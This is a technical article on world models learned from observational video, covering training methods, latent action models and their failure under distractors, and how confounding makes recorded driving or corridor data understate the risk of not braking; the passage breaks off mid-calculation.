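# World models trained on observational data and their safety implications

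## What is a world model?

A world model is a learned computer model that predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to an action. Given a camera's view of a corridor and the command to turn left, it predicts the state of the corridor a moment later, as a picture, a map of objects or a list of numbers. Engineers use such predictions to choose actions for robots and cars, and to train and test the software that controls them. Many recent world models learn mainly from observational data, meaning recordings, such as street video or sensor logs, in which the model did not choose the actions.

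The idea is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality and try actions out on it before they act. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford policy brief, illustrates this with someone who reasons through whether a bridge design would work before building it. Since the 1950s, control engineers have used models that predict the next state from the current state and a candidate action (LeCun, 2022, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*). Richard Sutton's 1990 Dyna design combined acting, learning a model from the results, and planning with that model in a single loop. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber revived the term "world model" when they trained a game-playing agent inside a neural network's predictions of the game.

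### The parts of the model

Picture a delivery robot rolling down a hospital corridor towards a woman who is walking the other way and looking at her phone. The standard notation, which Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, sets out, starts from the hidden state $s_t$. This is the complete situation at time $t$: where the robot and the woman are, how fast each is moving, whether she has noticed the robot, whether somebody is standing behind the linen trolley. The robot has no direct access to it. The robot receives an observation $o_t$, say a camera frame and a laser scan, and carries out an action $a_t$, such as slowing down or steering left. The environment then moves on:

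$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad o_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_{t+1}).$$

The sign $\sim$ means "drawn from". The same action in the same situation can have several outcomes, since the woman may step to either side.

A single frame leaves out much of what matters. It does not show whether the woman is walking or standing still, and a person who has just gone behind the trolley does not appear in it at all. The model therefore works from the history $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, everything the robot has observed and done so far. A component called the encoder, $\phi$, compresses that history into a latent state, $z_t = \phi(h_t)$. The core of the world model is then the distribution

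$$p_\theta(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. This is action-conditioned prediction: what follows if the robot takes this particular action. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the safety literature, let the same distribution cover the next observation, a reward for progress on the task, a safety cost, and a signal for events such as the end of the task.

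The latent state can be a bad summary of the history. Zhu gives the extreme case of an encoder that outputs the same constant for every history, which makes the next latent state perfectly predictable but useless for any decision. A subtler failure matters more for safety. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in something the system needs to choose a safe action. In the corridor example, the robot's predicted delivery time may be the same whether or not a child has just slipped behind the trolley, so training the encoder around delivery times does little to make it retain information about the child.

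A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action from what it has observed, written $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)$, where $g$ is the task. The policy of whoever acted in the recordings is called the behaviour policy. Suppose the robot's makers fixed cameras to the trolleys that hospital porters push, and trained the model on a year of that footage. The behaviour policy would be the porters' way of working, which includes braking early for anyone looking at a phone. The footage would contain thousands of these early stops and almost no cases in which a trolley kept its speed near someone looking at a phone. An agent that gathers its own experience has an advantage here. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) observes that such an agent's trials supply data from the regions where its decisions most need an accurate model.

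The software predicts more than one step ahead by using each prediction as the starting point for the next, which produces a sequence called a rollout. If each step is half a second, a six-step rollout covers three seconds, and a mistake about the woman's position in the first step carries over into the other five.

When a robot acts on the model's predictions, those actions also change what it observes next. If the robot steers left, its camera shows a different stretch of corridor, and the woman may look up and step aside. Engineers call this closed-loop operation. Comparing the model's predictions with stored footage is not closed-loop, because the next frame is the same whatever the model outputs.

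### Three uses

The most direct use is planning. A planner takes a set of candidate action sequences, has the model roll each one out, and picks the sequence with the best predicted outcome. For a robot that has to reach a goal, Zhu writes the problem as

$$\min_{a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1}} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}(z_{t+H}, z_g)\big],$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $z_g$ is the latent state that corresponds to the goal, and each latent state along the way comes from $p_\theta$. The robot usually carries out only the first action, observes again, and plans afresh, a procedure known as model predictive control. Fresh observations can correct a bad prediction if they arrive in time. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot for which they do not: its latent state loses an obstacle that has passed out of view, the model predicts a clear path, the planner selects that path, and a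 delay in execution leaves too little room to stop. The formula also contains no term for the woman in the corridor. Unless the designers add a safety cost, a perfectly accurate prediction of a collision will not by itself steer the planner away from it.

Developers can also use the world model to train a policy. The policy picks an action, the model predicts the next latent state, and a learned reward predictor scores it. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) adjusts the policy over many of these simulated trials. The finished policy may run on the robot without the world model, but it can still carry errors it learned from the model. Replacing the model later does not change a policy already in use.

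The remaining use is testing, in which the model simulates the environment while engineers run a policy in it, generate difficult situations, or rank several policies. An error in the simulation can lead engineers to approve a dangerous policy for use on the road, even though the model itself takes no action in the physical world. According to Wang and colleagues, the value of such a test depends on whether the model is sufficiently independent of the system under test and whether the simulated situations cover those of real operation. That independence is in doubt when a company trains its driving policy and its test environment on the same recordings.

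### What a world model is not

Zhang and colleagues distinguish world models, which predict what an environment does in response to an action, from language models, which predict the next piece of a text. The distinction is less sharp in Zhu's account, because text often describes actions and their consequences. A language model trained to predict the next word can therefore learn something about both, and may acquire an implicit world model. Wang and colleagues apply a functional test to large general-purpose models of this sort, counting one as a world model only to the extent that it predicts the consequences of actions and some decision depends on those predictions.

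A video generator without action input continues a clip. In Zhu's notation it learns $p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{\le t})$, which leaves out the action $a_t$, so it averages over whatever the people in its training videos tended to do. Given the porters' footage, it would show the trolley slowing down as the woman comes near. Users cannot ask it what would happen if the trolley did not slow down. Better picture quality does not change this, and Chen and Zhu (2026), in *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, warn against "visual conflation", the mistaken belief that a model that generates realistic video must have captured physics and cause.

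Like a world model, a conventional physics simulator accepts actions, but people write its rules by hand. An engineer who has to vouch for its results can read its assumptions and check whether they hold on a given site. With a learned simulator, which may itself be a world model, the assumptions concern the training data and how far the model generalises beyond them, and these are much harder to inspect. A digital twin mirrors a particular asset, such as one factory or one turbine, and operators keep it synchronised with the original. The term is used loosely, though, and Zhang and colleagues describe world models as offering cities a digital twin.

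The boundary with policies is one of function, and some systems straddle it. Zhu splits the joint prediction of the next action and the next observation in two equivalent ways:

$$p(o_{t+1}, a_t \mid h_t, g) = \pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)\, p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, g) = p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, g)\, p(a_t \mid h_t, o_{t+1}, g).$$

The middle expression describes choosing an action and then predicting its result. The expression on the right describes predicting the future scene and then using an inverse dynamics model, the last factor, to infer which action would lead to it. A world-action model is a robot policy that learns to predict scene and action together. Wang and colleagues recommend analyzing the functions separately even when one network performs them all. An unsafe movement can come from a wrong prediction, a badly chosen objective or a faulty translation into motor commands, and each needs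 a different fix.

### The dispute over the term

Researchers agree on little of this vocabulary. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who co-founded the company World Labs, calls "world model" one of the most overloaded terms in AI. In World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), she sorts these systems by what they output. Renderers output observations, meaning pixels for human eyes. A rendered city may look flawless from a drone but fall apart when someone tries to drive through it. Simulators output state, meaning geometry and dynamics that a program can compute on. Planners output actions. Li's planner category is broader than the search procedure described above, because it includes policies that don't use a model. She regards the three as projections of one underlying body of knowledge and considers simulation the most consequential. Her company builds simulation products,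 so she has a commercial interest in that ranking, but the taxonomy doesn't depend on it.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, uses the term more narrowly. In a podcast quoted in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), he said that a world model lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". In his 2022 paper, the model fills in what perception has missed and predicts plausible future states, using an abstract representation that holds only what is relevant to the task. On this view, predicting every pixel wastes capacity on details such as the glare on the corridor floor.

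According to the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a 2025 critique by Eric Xing and colleagues holds that a world model should simulate the "actionable possibilities" of the real world for reasoning and acting. They do not consider an exhaustive copy or a plausible-looking future to be the goal. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026), which builds on their work, describes this ability as a thought experiment in which the machine simulates alternative futures, including counterfactual ones, and compares how well they serve a goal.

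The Shanghai group defines a world model as a compression of the physical world's state transitions under finite computing resources. It objects that Li's categories sort the outputs of a representation without specifying what the representation is or how to build it. Against LeCun, it argues that reconstructing the picture, though not the final aim, is a good way to find out what the compression has lost, and that only testing will show how much this matters. The group's one-sentence definition leaves out actions, which come in only when the group spells out what the model should compress. Taken literally, the definition would include a weather forecasting system, yet the group classes one such system as a scientific simulator and denies that it is an agentic world model. Some researchers would accept the wider reading. *AI and World Models* (2026) cites Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist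 AI", in which a world model serves a system that forms theories but does not act on the world.

This quarrel is partly about words. The Shanghai group says the same of the split between understanding and prediction, which it treats as a difference over which capability comes first. But two of the disagreements have practical consequences. One is whether a model must accept an action as input, because a planner cannot use a model that doesn't to compare actions. The other is whether a model predicts pixels or a latent state. An inspector can watch a predicted video and notice that the woman has vanished, although realistic video may also hide physical errors. Wang and colleagues caution that a compact latent state may lack information about a hazard without anyone being able to see that it is missing. In Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge*, Li argues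 that the requirements for regulators differ greatly depending on what a system does. The policy brief she co-wrote adds that legal thresholds should not rest on her categories, since developers can easily game or outgrow them, and ties safeguards to the setting in which a system operates.

### Who is building them

In late 2026, the companies building world models include Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Alibaba and Tencent, and younger companies such as World Labs, Odyssey and LeCun's Paris-based AMI Labs. Their aims range from design and film to robotics and driving. Waymo, for instance, uses a world model to generate traffic situations that its robotaxis rarely meet, while Overworld, a small company in Rhode Island, is building video game scenes that adapt as the player moves through them. World Labs has moved from generating scenes towards robotics. According to its *Research & Insights* page,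 it bought the robotics company SceniX in July, announced its Atlas model on 1 September and decided four weeks later to join the chipmaker AMD. Atlas generates detailed three-dimensional environments from a single image, according to SiliconANGLE's *Fei-Fei Li's World Labs debuts Atlas* (2026). The most commercially mature kinds of world model pose the least physical risk. Zhang and colleagues rate renderers as the most mature of Li's categories and planners as the least. They write that some autonomous vehicles and warehouse robots work reliably within bounded domains, but most robot demonstrations still consist of short, narrow tasks in controlled laboratories.

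## How does a model learn from video that records no actions?

Most video includes no record of the actions taken during filming. Footage from a camera on a hospital trolley, for example, shows the corridor moving past but doesn't record how hard the porter pushed or when he began to brake. Developers therefore usually train a world model in two stages. In pre-training, the model uses a very large amount of video to learn how scenes tend to change. In post-training, it uses a much smaller set of recordings, in which every frame is paired with the machine's action, to learn how commands change a scene.

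Recorded actions are scarce because somebody has to operate the machine to produce them. For a robot arm this usually means teleoperation, in which a person steers the arm by remote control while a computer logs its movements. In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) note that this requires expert operators and repeated calibration. In *DreamDojo*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) list the robot datasets used for earlier world models. The widely used DROID collection has 350 hours from 564 scenes, and AgiBot-World has 2,900 hours from 106, while DreamDojo's human video dataset has 44,711 hours. They add that robot recordings are mostly expert demonstrations. These contain few clumsy or pointless movements, and models trained on them often fail to respond when a user commands such a movement.

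### Generating future frames

The most direct training method makes a network produce the next frames of a video. Nvidia's Cosmos models work this way. First a video autoencoder, a network that shrinks frames to a compact grid of numbers and can expand them again, compresses a clip into $x$. The training program then draws random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size and mixes the two,

$$x_\sigma = (1-\sigma)\,x + \sigma\,\epsilon,$$

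where $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, is the share of noise. The network $u_\theta$ receives the mixture, the noise level and some conditions $c$, such as the opening frame, a text or an action, and estimates the difference between noise and clip. For Cosmos-Predict2.5, Gao and colleagues give the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|u_\theta(x_\sigma,\sigma,c) - (\epsilon - x)\big\|^2 .$$

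To generate a video, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step. DreamDojo, a robot world model built on Cosmos, uses 35 steps. The opening frame stays free of noise throughout, so the video continues from it.

This loss gives every position in the compressed clip the same weight. A corridor wall fills more positions than a hand on a door handle, so errors about the wall add correspondingly more to the loss. The loss also scores each frame separately. Gao and colleagues therefore added a second term to DreamDojo's loss, weighted at 0.1, that compares the predicted change between successive frames with the real change.

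LeCun and other critics of pixel prediction expect it to make a model use its capacity on background and neglect the small objects that people handle. Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach* by training Nvidia's newer Cosmos 3 models on between 300 and 30,000 hours of video from head-mounted cameras, worn by some 14,000 people at work in homes, bakeries, farms and repair shops. The recordings included the position of the wearer's hands and upper body in every frame, and the models received these movements as actions. From one frame and the movements, a model had to predict the next 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds. The researchers measured how much the outlines of the hands and handled objects overlapped with those in the real video. Because the tracking software makes mistakes, even a perfect prediction would score only about 0.93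 for hands and 0.90 for objects.

With a hundred times more video, both scores improved, but the hand score came close to its limit while the object score levelled off far below it. The overlap for objects rose by 0.14 in the 16-billion-parameter model and by 0.10 in the 4-billion-parameter one. In one example, the predicted hands are almost exactly in the right place, but the sheet of paper they are folding has the wrong shape throughout. When the researchers also drew the wearer's skeleton into the input picture, 1,000 hours of video produced more accurate hands than 30,000 hours had without it. Of the changes they tried, only a new noise schedule, which shifts the training signal from the general scene to the things being handled, raised the level at which the object score stopped improving, and a large gap remained.

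These results fit the critics' argument, with two reservations. Each larger data budget also meant more training computation, so the curves do not isolate the effect of data. Every model in the study also generates frames, so the results do not show whether a different kind of loss would handle objects better. Whatever the cause, when someone uses such a model to check a robot's plan, the predicted video can misplace the cup the robot is holding even if it places the gripper correctly.

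Google DeepMind's Genie generates frames of a scene that a viewer can steer, even though its training videos contain no record of anyone's controls. It infers its own set of actions from the changes between frames, using the latent action method described later. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, a survey of video models by Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), Genie showed that a system can learn interactive environments from unlabelled video.

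### Predicting in latent space

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, never generates a picture during training. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a game of filling in gaps. The training program cuts a clip into small blocks and hides some of them. An encoder $E$ turns the visible blocks $x$ into lists of numbers. A predictor $P$ then estimates the numbers that a slowly updated copy of the encoder, $\bar{E}$, assigns to the hidden blocks when it sees the whole clip $y$:

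$$\big\| P(\Delta, E(x)) - \mathrm{sg}\big(\bar{E}(y)\big) \big\|_1 .$$

Here $\Delta$ is an input that specifies which blocks are missing to the predictor, and the bars with subscript 1 denote the sum of the absolute differences. The label $\mathrm{sg}$ ("stop gradient") means that training does not adjust the target to match the prediction. Without these precautions, the system could reach a perfect score by assigning the same numbers to every clip, like the useless constant encoder in the previous section.

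Because the comparison is between lists of numbers, the encoder can drop details nobody could predict, such as the position of each leaf on a tree, and keep the path of a moving ball. It may also drop hazards that are hard to predict. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, concludes that researchers must test a latent state separately for prediction and for choosing actions, because it can be good enough for the first but not the second.

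Assran and colleagues pre-trained their model on a million still images and more than a million hours of internet video, mostly YouTube tutorials and general YouTube clips. They filtered the general clips by keeping scenes that resembled those in established collections of human activity. Increasing the number of videos from 2 million to 22 million raised average accuracy on six recognition tasks by 1.0 point, less than the 1.5 points gained from a larger encoder.

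The second stage needed far less data. The team froze the encoder and trained a new predictor of about 300 million parameters on under 62 hours of robot recordings from DROID. They call these recordings unlabelled because the training ignored what task the arm was doing and whether it succeeded. But each frame comes with seven numbers that give the gripper's position, its orientation and how far it is open, and the team used the change in these numbers from one frame to the next as the action. The data is therefore labelled for action-conditioned prediction. The loss has two parts. The first measures the error in predicting the next latent state from the true current one. The second feeds that prediction back into the model and measures the error in the prediction that follows, which trains the model to limit the errors that build up in a rollout.

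To control a robot, the user supplies a photograph of the desired result. The planner samples 800 candidate actions, predicts the latent state each would lead to, and keeps those whose predicted states are closest to the latent state of the photograph. It then samples again around the actions it kept, for ten rounds in total. The robot carries out the best action, and the planner starts over. The team limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because larger ones are rare in the training data.

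They tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in DROID and compared it with two other models. Octo, a policy that copies recorded behaviour, was pre-trained on over a million robot trajectories and then fine-tuned on all of DROID. A Cosmos model was pre-trained on 20 million hours of video and fine-tuned on DROID, and the team used it for planning only in the second laboratory.

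| Task | V-JEPA 2, both labs | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% | 50% | 0% |

Each figure for a single laboratory comes from ten trials, so one trial changes it by ten percentage points. V-JEPA 2's lead over Octo in placing objects is too large to be chance, but there is no meaningful difference in moving a box the arm already held, where V-JEPA 2 succeeded 75% of the time and Octo 70%. The comparison with Cosmos reflects speed as much as how well each model predicts. Generating video took so long that the Cosmos planner could consider only 80 candidates per round and still needed four minutes for each action, compared with 16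 seconds for V-JEPA 2.

The tasks were also easier than they sound. For picking and placing, the team supplied two intermediate photographs, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination, and the system switched between them after a fixed number of steps. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked, because the model has to infer from the image which direction is forward. The robot also stood still while the planner worked. A person walks about 20 metres in 16 seconds, so a planner this slow could not steer a robot through an occupied corridor. The experiment does show that 62 hours of action records, added to a million hours of video, can be enough for short movements at a table in an unfamiliar room.

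### Training a policy on imagined rollouts

The Dreamer family of systems trains its policy on a world model's rollouts, with no robot or game running. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the predicted reward $\hat r$ over $H$ imagined steps:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \hat r(z_{t+k}, a_{t+k})\Big], \qquad a_{t+k}\sim\pi(\cdot\mid z_{t+k}),\quad z_{t+k+1}\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid z_{t+k},a_{t+k}).$$

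Kim describes the latent state in these systems as a belief state, a running summary of what the agent should believe about the parts of the world it cannot currently see. Dreamer 4, a recent member of the family, is one of the models that Wu and colleagues single out for using imagined trajectories in planning and control.

The reward term in the loss changes what the latent state holds. Kim places world models on a line between those that must reproduce the whole picture and those, such as the game-playing program MuZero, that keep only what helps predict how well the agent will do. Dreamer lies in between or closer to MuZero, depending on the terms in its loss. Moving towards MuZero's end frees capacity for the task but loses detail, including any that the designers forgot to reward. Imagined practice also needs more from the data than either method above. Unlabelled video can teach a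 network what scenes look like, but the transition model needs actions and the policy needs some source of reward.

### World-action models

A world-action model has no separate planner. Zhu splits its joint prediction into a prediction of the future scene and an inverse dynamics model. This design suits unlabelled video because the scene prediction contains no action, so any video can train it, and only the inverse dynamics model needs recorded actions. The two parts may share an internal representation, train under a common loss, or run as two generators that exchange information.

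Developers have scaled these systems quickly. Dong and colleagues report that Being-H0.7, a world-action model from 2026, learned from 200,000 hours of first-person video, and that companies such as Dyna Robotics claim to have larger collections. On unlabelled clips, the training loss rewards the model for predicting what the people in the video did next. When the robot later generates a probable scene and then the actions that lead to it, it indirectly imitates those people's choices. It doesn't compare the outcomes of different actions unless its developers add a planner.

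Developers often judge such policies by how closely their actions match those in stored data. Dong and colleagues object that this measure combines errors in perception, the robot's own movement, the behaviour of objects and the choice of action. Developers cannot tell from a falling error which of these has improved.

### Filling in the missing actions

Developers can reconstruct the missing actions and include them in pre-training. The older method is to train an inverse dynamics model to predict the recorded actions in a few labelled clips, then use it to label the rest. This model sees the frames before and after an action, so its task is easier than that of a policy, which must choose the action before the later frame exists. In 2022, OpenAI's Video PreTraining project applied this method to online videos of people playing Minecraft, and others applied it to driving videos. *Latent Action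 Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) says the approach remains one of the simplest and most successful. However, if the few labelled clips lack some actions or some kinds of background, the labels on the remaining video become unreliable.

A latent action model needs no recorded actions at first. It consists of two networks that train together. One looks at two successive frames and produces a short code $c_t$. The other receives only the earlier frame and the code, and has to reconstruct the later frame:

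$$c_t = \psi_{\text{inv}}(o_t, o_{t+1}), \qquad \hat o_{t+1} = \psi_{\text{fwd}}(o_t, c_t), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|o_{t+1}-\hat o_{t+1}\|^2 .$$

The code is too small to hold the whole later frame, so it has to hold a summary of what changed. If only a robot arm is moving, the most compact summary is the arm's action. Developers can then train a policy to predict codes on all the unlabelled video, and afterwards fit a small decoder that translates codes into motor commands. A few labelled recordings may be enough to fit the decoder.

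DreamDojo, developed largely by Nvidia researchers, uses such codes at the largest scale for which details have been published. Its 44,711 hours of first-person video include 55 hours from the developers' own laboratory and 829 from a public collection; crowdworkers filmed the rest in homes, shops, schools, offices and factories. A latent action model with 700 million parameters compresses each change between frames into 32 numbers, and the world model learns to predict video from these numbers. To adapt it to a robot, Gao and colleagues replace the layer that takes in actions and train the whole network further on that robot's recorded movements. They present the result as a tool for remote operation, for planning and for testing policies without running the robot.

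They also measured how much the codes contribute. All versions started from Cosmos-Predict2.5 and finished training on the same robot data, so only the stage in between differed. They compared the versions by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which expresses in decibels how closely a predicted image matches the real one, pixel by pixel. On scenes modelled on the public collection, a version without human video reached 19.95. Adding human video without any actions did not help (19.92). With the inferred codes as latent actions, the figure rose to 20.34, and with hand positions measured by a headset it was 20.47. The codes thus gave about three quarters of the improvement that measured actions gave, without requiring anyone to record actions.

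The whole benefit is small, though, since half a decibel corresponds to roughly a tenth less squared error. Volunteers who compared videos side by side saw a clearer difference. They preferred the larger of the two finished DreamDojo models to Cosmos-Predict2.5 in 73.5% of cases for physical correctness and in 72.6% for following the commanded action. On unusual actions, such as reaching for an object and missing it, a simple design choice helped more than pre-training on human video. Supplying each action with the frames it affects, instead of supplying the entire action sequence to every frame, gained 1.3 decibels, while pre-training gained at most 0.6. A faster version that needs four denoising steps runs at 10.8 frames per second instead of 2.7, but loses 0.9 decibels over a one-minute rollout.

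### When the background moves as well

Suppose a fixed camera films a robot arm sorting vials while nurses walk past behind it. The arm changes a small patch of the image, and a passing nurse changes a much larger one. The code has both changes to summarise, and nothing in the loss marks either as the action. Researchers call the nurses, and anything else that moves independently of the arm, distractors. A shaking camera has the same effect because it shifts the entire image.

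Lee and colleagues analyse the problem in a simplified, linear setting. They split the change between two frames into the part that the action causes, $q$, and everything else, $\varepsilon$:

$$o_{t+1} - o_t = q + \varepsilon .$$

The reconstructing network receives the earlier frame, which shows where the nurse was. Her new position appears only in the later frame, and the network can get that information only through the code, so including it in the code lowers the loss. Lee and colleagues prove that, in the linear case and with sufficiently varied backgrounds, every optimal solution yields a code that contains some information about the new background. They build on earlier theory showing that a linear latent action model behaves like principal component analysis, a statistical method that keeps the directions in which data vary most. If passers-by vary more than the arm does, the code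 captures them first.

The average size of the disturbance equals how often the background changes multiplied by how strongly the encoder's output reacts to a change. Developers have little control over the number of nurses, but they can choose the encoder.

Lee and colleagues found this leak in LAPA, an existing latent action model, whose code carried the appearance of the future frame as well as the movement. They used recordings of a real robot and edited copies in which a simulated robot of another type makes the same movement. They gave LAPA's inverse network the original frame followed by the next frame from the edited copy. If the resulting code had held only the movement, the second network would have drawn the original robot one step later, but it drew something close to the other robot. Image quality fell by 7.3 decibels when measured against the correct frame, but by only 1.9 when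 measured against the edited one.

In 2025, Nikulin and colleagues measured how much visual distractors damage control. They used four simulated bodies, including a running cheetah and a walking humanoid, and recorded 5,000 expert runs for each. They then added 60 background videos, camera shake and changes in the body's colour to the plain scenes. They trained LAPO, the latent action method that many later ones build on, and tested how well the true actions could be predicted from its codes with a linear formula. With distractors, the codes were so poor that a policy trained on them did worse than one that only imitated the few labelled runs.

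Several changes improved the legibility of the codes eightfold. The inverse network now compared frames up to ten steps apart, which alone doubled legibility. The code grew from 128 numbers to 8,192, and the model predicted a latent state instead of pixels. Yet performance on the tasks only doubled and barely passed plain imitation. Nikulin and colleagues' explanation is that a code with 8,192 numbers contains the true action but also describes the rest of the scene. The policy has to learn to predict the whole code, so it learns in part to output the background.

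Using recorded actions earlier did help. Every latent action method eventually needs some of them to train the decoder. The researchers also used those labelled runs, about 2.5% of the data, to train the codes, requiring them to predict the true action. Average performance rose by a factor of 4.2, to 0.44, where 1 is the performance of imitation with every action recorded. The supervised codes also generalized better to unseen background videos than a plain inverse dynamics model did.

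However, pre-training brought no gain over imitating the labelled runs from scratch when the unlabelled video showed different bodies from the one the policy had to control, as is the case for every robot that learns from people. The team also tuned its methods using true actions that a developer would not normally have, so the scores are closer to an upper limit than to what one should expect in practice.

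### Remedies and their limits

Lee and colleagues examine three remedies and explain each by the principle that the code for a movement should stay the same when the background changes. The simplest remedy is to use an encoder that reacts less to the background. DINOv2, a widely used image encoder, tends to respond to objects, and latent action models built on it attended to the manipulation more than those that used raw pixels.

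Another remedy is to film the same movement under two conditions and use the code from one recording to reconstruct the other. Only information shared by both recordings can help with the reconstruction, so the model learns to leave the rest out of the code. In practice developers use two cameras, which removes the effect of viewpoint but not that of the nurse, who appears in both recordings.

The remaining remedy makes the code predict a label that ignores the background, such as the recorded action. For two codes $c$ and $\tilde c$ of the same movement against different backgrounds, Lee and colleagues prove the bound

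$$\mathbb{E}\,\|W(c-\tilde c)\|^2 \le 6\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + 3\eta ,$$

where $W$ is the linear map from code to label, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}$ is the error in predicting the label, and $\eta$ measures how much the label itself varies with the background. The bound covers the full code only if the label has at least as many numbers as the code. A gripper action with seven numbers cannot pin down a code with 32, and the part that $W$ ignores may still hold the passers-by. The theory is linear, but the remedies also worked in small nonlinear models with a noisy strip in the picture, and Lee and colleagues report improvements on the simulated bodies with distractors and on real robot recordings.

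*Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) describes MaskLAM, a method that needs no action labels while it learns the codes. An image segmentation program outlines the robot, and only reconstruction errors inside the outline count. Predicting the background better no longer lowers the loss, so training does not push the code to describe the background. The method was tested on the same four simulated bodies, with only four background videos, and on ten simulated tasks for a robot arm. In the table, 1 is the expert's result. MaskLAM's figures come from runs with exact outlines from the simulator.

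| Method | Bodies, plain background | Bodies, distractors | Arm, plain background | Arm, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Nikulin and colleagues' method, with action labels | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| MaskLAM | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

With outlines from the segmentation program instead of the simulator, the score for the bodies with distractors was 0.36, so imperfect outlines lowered the score only a little. On the arm, MaskLAM scored higher than the method that uses labels, but labels are still useful for the moving bodies. The same tests cast doubt on optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the image moves, which Lee and colleagues recommend as one of the targets when action labels are missing. A method that trains codes on optical flow scored only 0.09 on the bodies with distractors, barely above LAPO, and scored below LAPO on the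 arm. Fechner and colleagues ran this method themselves and adapted its settings, so its developers might have achieved better results.

Masking requires the machine to be visible in its own recordings. In both of Fechner and colleagues' test suites, the camera films the robot from outside. A dashboard camera hardly shows the car, and the car's movement appears as a shift of everything else in view. Researchers also disagree about what codes trained on first-person video capture. Lee and colleagues write that such codes tend to record how the camera moved instead of physical change. Gao and colleagues report that DreamDojo's codes specifically capture the wearer's actions. Their evidence is selected pairs of frames from different bodies that make the same movement and have similar codes. These pairs show that the codes can match movements, but not how much else the codes contain. In DreamDojo's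 case, later training on recorded robot actions may also correct some of the codes' errors.

People are hard to account for in this line of work. Lee and colleagues name the motion of other agents as a typical distractor, and their analysis assumes that this motion does not depend on what the robot does and that whoever acted in the recordings ignored it. Neither assumption holds in the hospital corridor, where porters brake for the woman with the phone and she steps aside for the trolley. If the code includes her step, the model may treat it as part of the action "drive on", which affects whether recovered actions can support causal predictions at all. If a remedy keeps her movements out of the code, the world model has to predict them from the earlier frames alone.

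## Can watching alone show what an action would cause?

In the hospital footage, thousands of trolleys keep their speed and almost none hit anyone, but the porters kept that speed because they could see that the way was clear. A planner has to predict what would happen if the robot kept its speed, even in corridors where a porter would have braked, but the footage shows only what usually happened when a porter chose not to brake.

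Statisticians distinguish two quantities. $P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{action})$ is how often the outcome occurs among recorded cases that contain the action. $P(\text{outcome} \mid do(\text{action}))$ is how often it would occur if someone set the action from outside, regardless of which action the situation would normally have led to. Finding the first quantity is called conditioning, and setting the action is called an intervention.

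Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, use a lawn sprinkler to explain the difference between observing an action and taking it. The season affects both how long the sprinkler runs and how much it rains, and both make the pavement slippery. If a farmer looks up the days on which the sprinkler ran for ten minutes, most will come from one part of the year and share its weather. If the farmer switches the sprinkler on for ten minutes, the season no longer affects how long it runs, so the run time is no longer linked to the rain. The season is a confounder, a common cause of the action and of something else that affects the outcome. Kaddour and colleagues add that a model with some of its causal arrows reversed, so that slippery pavement leads to rain, can fit the same records equally well, and the two models' predictions differ only when somebody intervenes.

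### A hazard outside the picture

Suppose a dashboard camera misses a hazard that the driver can see, such as a cyclist coming from the side. The hazard is present 10% of the time. Drivers brake 95% of the time when it is present and 5% of the time when it isn't. Failing to brake for a hazard causes a crash 80% of the time. In 10,000 recorded situations, the counts would be as follows.

| | Hazard | No hazard | Total |
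|---|---|---|---|
| Driver brakes | 950 | 450 | 1,400 |
| Driver does not brake | 50 | 8,550 | 8,600 |

Of the 50 drivers who fail to brake for a hazard, 40 crash. The recordings therefore show 40 crashes in 8,600 cases without braking, or about 0.5%. A machine that never brakes would meet all 1,000 hazards and crash 800 times, which is 8% of all situations and 17 times the recorded rate. With $h$ for the presence or absence of the hazard, the two calculations are

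$$P(\text{crash} \mid \text{no brake}) = \sum_h P(\text{crash} \mid \text{no brake}, h)\,P(h \mid \text{no brake}) \approx 0.005,$$

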